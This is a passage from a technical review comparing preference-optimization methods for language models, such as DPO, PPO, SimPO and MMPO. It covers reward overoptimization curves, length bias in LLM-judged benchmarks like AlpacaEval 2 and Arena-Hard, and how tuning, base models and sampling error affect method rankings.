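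A win rate from one training run is a single point on a curve that rises and then falls as KL divergence increases. If a researcher tests DPO at one setting and PPO at another, one method may win only because it is closer to its peak. The first Reddit comparison is open to this objection because it reported win rates at several sampling temperatures but not at several amounts of KL divergence.

The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, and that curve is essentially the best-of-N formula. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall more than they support one exact equation. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because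 a win rate can't go below zero.

Length explained only part of the overoptimization. Earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates a preference for long outputs in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well output length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features like length. However, adding a length correction to DPO's loss did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

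DPO's loss and its accuracy in predicting the preferred summary were only weakly related to the win rate, so they were of little use for detecting a decline. The likelihood of the preferred summaries was more informative. As it fell, the win rate first improved and then declined. To find the peak, the researchers still needed a judge to score the summaries themselves.

### The case for a cheap reward

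A reward that is known or inexpensive to evaluate makes overoptimization measurable, which is a good reason to keep small tasks. The 2024 study of DPO, IPO and SLiC covered 63 combinations of method, model size and β, or about 300 policies including intermediate checkpoints. Collecting 500 human judgements per policy would take about 150,000 judgements, more than twice the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released after thousands of hours of labeling. Using GPT-4 instead of human judges made the study affordable. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model for the same reason, since fitting their curves required many precise measurements of small effects.

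In open-ended chat, researchers can measure the score that a policy maximizes, but they often can't check at every stage whether people still like the outputs, because that costs far more. If they use a second reward model instead, it may share the first one's flaws. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own set-up, where the proxy model and the gold model that stands in for people may be more alike than a proxy and a person would be. Their gold model also can't reveal cases in which labelers choose an answer that only looks right.

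A reward that is easy to compute can still be hard to maximize. Test cases for a program are easy to run, for example, but most attempts at a hard problem fail them. Researchers could make the film-review task harder by requiring three unrelated properties, each of which a program or classifier can check. If each appears independently in 10% of the reference policy's reviews, only one review in 1,000 has all three. Reaching a 95% success rate would then take at least 6.36 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy instead of 0.49, and researchers could still score every output exactly.

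## Do newer benchmarks rank the methods more reliably?

Newer benchmarks for general chat, mathematics and code have more varied prompts and longer answers than the film-review and Reddit tasks, and they show some differences between methods that don't appear in Reddit summaries. But the ranking of methods still changes with the benchmark, the training settings and the base model. Most of the recent comparisons are also between DPO and other offline methods, so they provide little evidence about how DPO compares with PPO.

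Three chat benchmarks are especially common, and all use an LLM judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a version of GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

### Ahead on chat, behind on mathematics

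Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in an output. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an output's total probability. If each token has a probability of 50%, a 20-token answer is about 1,000 times less likely than a 10-token one, but the average per token is the same. The margin γ makes the policy keep separating the two outputs until the preferred one is ahead by at least that much.

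They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two versions. For the "base" version, they fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves and used existing preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For the "instruct" version, they started from the developers' chat model and had it write new pairs. The table adds two tests with checkable answers, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions).

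| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | SFT | 8.4% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 28.1% | 60.1% |
| | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 5.9 | 21.8% | 58.5% |
| | SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 6.0 | 22.2% | 59.2% |
| Mistral, instruct | SFT | 17.1% | 12.6% | 6.2 | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| | DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 40.3% | 60.5% |
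| | SimPO | 32.1% | 21.0% | 6.6 | 35.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3, base | SFT | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.2 | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| | DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 6.5 | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| | SimPO | 22.0% | 23.4% | 6.6 | 31.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3, instruct | SFT | 26.0% | 22.3% | 6.9 | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| | DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 7.0 | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| | SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 7.0 | 50.7% | 65.6% |

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four set-ups. On GSM8K it trailed by 5 and 7 points in two set-ups and was about level in the others. MMLU scores barely changed. Both methods also lowered the Llama 3 instruct model's GSM8K score by 18 or 19 points, which the chat results alone don't show.

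Methods that rank higher on chat tend to rank lower on mathematics, and this pattern extends well beyond SimPO. Meng and colleagues tested nine preference-learning methods, and the scores in their tables give a negative rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K in every set-up: about −0.25 and −0.46 for the two Mistral models, −0.75 for the Llama 3 base model and −0.85 for the instruct one. With only nine methods, the Mistral correlations could easily be due to chance, but the Llama correlations probably aren't.

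Differences in the methods' losses may explain why GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 rank them differently. Four of the nine methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include a supervised term for the preferred answer. On both Llama models, these four ranked highest on GSM8K and lowest on AlpacaEval 2. The term may protect skills the model already has while limiting how far its chat style can change. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO in a later experiment, its GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

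They also suggest other explanations for the drop in mathematics scores, including their training data and a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the test format. If the mismatch caused the drop, the models may have lost less mathematical ability than the scores imply.

### What the judges reward

LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. It is calculated by fitting a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then predicting the win rate if the lengths were equal. If a model wins half of its comparisons and the regression estimates that its extra length raised the log-odds of winning by 0.4, the corrected win rate is about 40%.

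Correcting for length can change the ranking. On the Mistral instruct model, CPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 were about 80% longer than DPO's. CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% versus 24.9%) but a lower one after the correction (23.8% versus 26.8%). Meng and colleagues used Arena-Hard without a length correction, and CPO ranked first of all the methods on it, with answers about 50% longer than SimPO's.

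SimPO's lead over DPO can depend on the length correction as well. In a later experiment with the Llama 3 instruct model, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs. SimPO led DPO by 53.7% to 48.2% with the correction, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, so it arguably achieved the same result with fewer words, an advantage if readers value brevity. The stronger reward model raised DPO's corrected score by 7.9 points, more than SimPO's lead over DPO in either experiment.

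A regression on length doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, and it doesn't correct for other habits, such as heavy formatting. In one published example, two SimPO models were asked what language people in Argentina speak. One gave a correct one-sentence answer. The other gave a formatted list of features of Argentine Spanish, which the researchers present as the better answer. But the list incorrectly gives "sh" as a possible Argentine pronunciation of "c" and "z", when that sound belongs to "ll" and "y". A judge that rewards detail has to catch such errors, or longer answers will gain from false claims.

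The chat benchmarks also resemble the film-review task, in which one classifier labeled the training pairs and scored the results. GPT-4 produced the scores used to create UltraFeedback's preference pairs, and GPT-4 models judge all three benchmarks. A method could therefore do well by efficiently learning the preferences in GPT-4's scores, whether or not people share them. In human voting on Chatbot Arena, Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place after SimPO training. This suggests the training helped, but it compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

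### The same methods in other hands

SimPO's advantage did not appear in two later studies, both by researchers proposing their own methods. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) compared DPO and SimPO with a new loss that adds a supervised term for the preferred answer and a penalty for making the words of the rejected answer too unlikely. They trained three small models on UltraFeedback using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters in place of most of the original ones.

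| Model | Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 4.56 | 7.5% |
| | DPO | 4.92 | 11.1% |
| | SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6% |
| | SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | SFT | 5.40 | 32.1% |
| | DPO | 5.30 | 39.0% |
| | SimPO | 5.72 | 25.8% |
| | SLIME | 5.93 | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | SFT | 4.71 | 7.6% |
| | DPO | 5.15 | 11.8% |
| | SimPO | 5.03 | 0.7% |
| | SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1% |

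On Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO scored below both DPO and the SFT model on MT-Bench. On Qwen3 4B, it beat DPO on MT-Bench but scored 13 points below it on Arena-Hard. On Gemma 3 4B, SimPO modestly improved on the SFT model's MT-Bench score, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 7.6% to 0.7%.

These results are weak evidence against SimPO, however. Afanasyev and Iov used the same settings for every model, with γ at 0.2, lower than any value in Meng and colleagues' main experiments. They may have tuned SLIME more carefully. They tried five values of one SLIME setting on Gemma 3, and the main comparison used the value that scored best on both benchmarks. Across those five values, MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.66 to 6.15 with no clear pattern, which suggests that differences of a few tenths can be noise.

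The other study, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025), introduces a method called MMPO. Najafi and Fyshe trained models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters and measured how often each one beat its own SFT model on the AlpacaEval 2 questions. They report that DPO beat SimPO in all their experiments and that they could not reproduce SimPO's published advantage.

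DPO's results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01, its win rate on Llama 3.2 1B fell from about 45% to 12% during five passes through the data. With β at 0.05, it ended at 51%. On a model with 360 million parameters, DPO with β at 0.01 reached 72% after one pass, higher than MMPO ever reached, and then fell to 53%. MMPO's results varied much less with β. A study that trained the 1-billion-parameter model for five passes with only one value of β could have found DPO either useless or competitive, depending on the value.

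Najafi and Fyshe compared three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.5), which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO because its β multiplies an average per token, while DPO's multiplies a total. The MMPO paper's formula for SimPO also leaves out the division by length, though this may only be a simplification in print. Meng and colleagues found this division essential. Without it, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's.

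MMPO's lead over DPO depended on model size. At 135 million parameters, MMPO's best win rate was 68% and DPO's was 16%. At 8 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, at 64.5% to 63.4%, and also did better on a set of general language tests. The largest models were trained with LoRA, so size was not the only difference. Even so, the smallest model's results give almost no indication of the largest model's.

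### What remains after equal tuning

If each team tunes its own method best, new methods will tend to win even when they are no better. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by comparing eight offline methods under a common procedure. Every method started from the same SFT model, and the researchers tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for most methods. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

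They included Reddit summaries, using Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit summaries | Arena-Hard win rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 15.1% |
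| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The Reddit task is saturated. Seven of the eight methods have win rates within 2.4 points of one another, and the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 1.8 points. The win rates are far above DPO's 61% in the original experiment, but the model, judge and tuning differ. Longer summaries may account for some of the increase, because the models could write up to 256 tokens and the comparison did not correct for length.

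On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) beat all four pointwise ones. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while a pointwise loss pushes one score up and the other down separately. Raising both scores by the same amount therefore changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. There are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight, so a random ranking would put the four pairwise methods on top one time in 70.

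Within the pairwise group, the differences were small. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points, with overlapping 95% intervals. Meng and colleagues had found a 7.5-point lead on the same benchmark with a similar base model and the same training data. Their lead may have been larger partly because they tried no β below 0.01 for DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. They probably didn't tune SimPO better than DPO, because they tried only one learning rate for SimPO in this set-up.

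Tuning a single setting could matter more than the choice of method. Adding a β parameter to ASFT raised its win rate on Reddit posts by 43.4 points. Starting from an SFT model, ORPO scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with its supervised term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Meng and colleagues had kept the term when they ranked ORPO well below DPO on Llama 3. A method's rank on chat benchmarks can therefore depend on a component that another team would remove, and removing it could hurt performance on mathematics, which the supervised term seems to protect.

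Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that offline methods differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to keep adjusting the scores of pairs it already ranks correctly. On an easy task, such as Reddit summaries, the model has enough capacity for this not to matter. On a very hard task, neither pointwise nor pairwise methods do well. Their results fit this account, since the two kinds of method were hard to tell apart when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on general chat. But they judged difficulty partly from the results they were trying to explain, so a better test would measure difficulty beforehand.

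### Mathematics, code and the base model

Tests with checkable answers avoid the biases of an LLM judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on pairs of mathematical solutions and averaged the results over six tests. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 30.2% and SimPO 28.9%, and the eight methods ranged from 28.4% to 30.2%. At 14 billion, DPO scored 32.8% and SimPO 31.5%. DPO therefore scored slightly higher than SimPO on mathematics, though it had scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard.

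In this experiment, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 66.8% to 83.0%, whereas in Meng and colleagues' experiments it lowered the score in every set-up. The most obvious difference is that this experiment trained on mathematical solutions and theirs trained on general chat. The chat experiments therefore do not show that DPO harms mathematical performance in general.

The preference data can't explain everything, though. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and its GSM8K score rose from 76.2% to 78.5%. Meng and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but their Llama 3 base model's score fell from 46.3% to 38.7%. The two models had learned from different supervised data and started with very different mathematical skill, and the training settings also differed.

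Djuhera and colleagues kept the training method and settings fixed and changed the preference data and the model. One of their five datasets contains only programming pairs. Training on it improved scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by about 12 points for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama's score fell from 55.0% to 45.1% while Qwen's rose slightly, from 59.2% to 59.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama's score fell 7 points and Qwen's again rose slightly. Whether programming pairs damaged other abilities therefore depended on the model, so anyone who tests a new loss on only one model could mistake an effect of the model for an effect of the loss.

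Some models may also have little to gain from the training being tested. In Afanasyev and Iov's experiments, Qwen3 4B scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before they fine-tuned it, slightly more than after SFT and any of the three preference-learning methods. They point out that its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 3B started at 1.01, so the same procedure looked highly effective on that model. Similarly, Qwen2.5 7B solved 2.9% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition before Gorbatovski and colleagues trained it, and at most 1.4% after training with any of the eight methods. But its average across all six tests more than doubled.

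### Offline data or offline losses?

The largest differences so far have come from the source of the training text. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat comparison, online DPO's win rate was 30 points higher than offline DPO's and also higher than GRPO's. The comparison used a different judge and opponent from Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, so the gaps are not directly comparable.

Even so, the choice of loss seems to matter less in the offline comparisons, at least among well-tuned pairwise methods. Whether training was offline or online is therefore a better first question about a new result than whether it used DPO or reinforcement learning. The algorithm still matters, since GRPO consistently beat DPO on instructions with checkable constraints, and iterative DPO did badly on competitive programming even with fresh samples.

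All five studies in this part are about offline learning, and none trained PPO. In their instruct set-ups, Meng and colleagues came somewhat closer to online training by sampling five answers per prompt from the starting model and pairing the best with the worst. They did this only once, so the data were not updated as the policy changed. They left a comparison between SimPO and PPO to future work. The broadest evidence on DPO versus PPO is still Ivison and colleagues' 11-benchmark comparison, in which PPO had a small average lead.

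### How small a difference each test can detect

Sampling error limits how small a gap between two methods a benchmark can reliably detect. The table gives the gap needed to exceed a 95% margin of error, under the cautious assumption that the two methods' results are independent. For MT-Bench, it also assumes that grades have a standard deviation of 2 points across questions.

| Test | Questions | Gap needed | What a clear gap still leaves open |
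|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, win rates near 91% | 500 | 3.5 points | Whether the winner only wrote longer summaries |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rates near 40% | 805 | 3.9 points | Whether people share the judge's tastes |
| Arena-Hard, win rates near 20% | 500 | 2.7 points | The same, and the effect of length if uncorrected |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.6 points on the 10-point scale | Whether people share the judge's tastes |
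| GSM8K, scores near 50% | 1,319 | 3.8 points | Whether the model reasons better or only fits the answer format |

MT-Bench is too small for most comparisons of competent methods. In Meng and colleagues' main results, SimPO never led DPO on MT-Bench by more than 0.3 points, and they attribute such differences to chance. Changing the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4 raised most scores by about a point, several times that lead. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are large enough to detect most of the leads Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO.

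More questions would not have prevented the contradictory results for SimPO, because sampling error was not the main cause. The margins in the table leave out the effects of changing the training seed, β or base model, any of which can change a score by more than the margin. To rank two methods, researchers would have to give both the same search over settings, repeat the best runs with new seeds, and do this on more than one family of models. They would also need to choose settings on different questions from those in the final test. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which favored the smallest β for every model, including those on which DPO then deteriorated. Meng and colleagues similarly found that increasing γ kept improving accuracy on such pairs after the win rate had started to fall.
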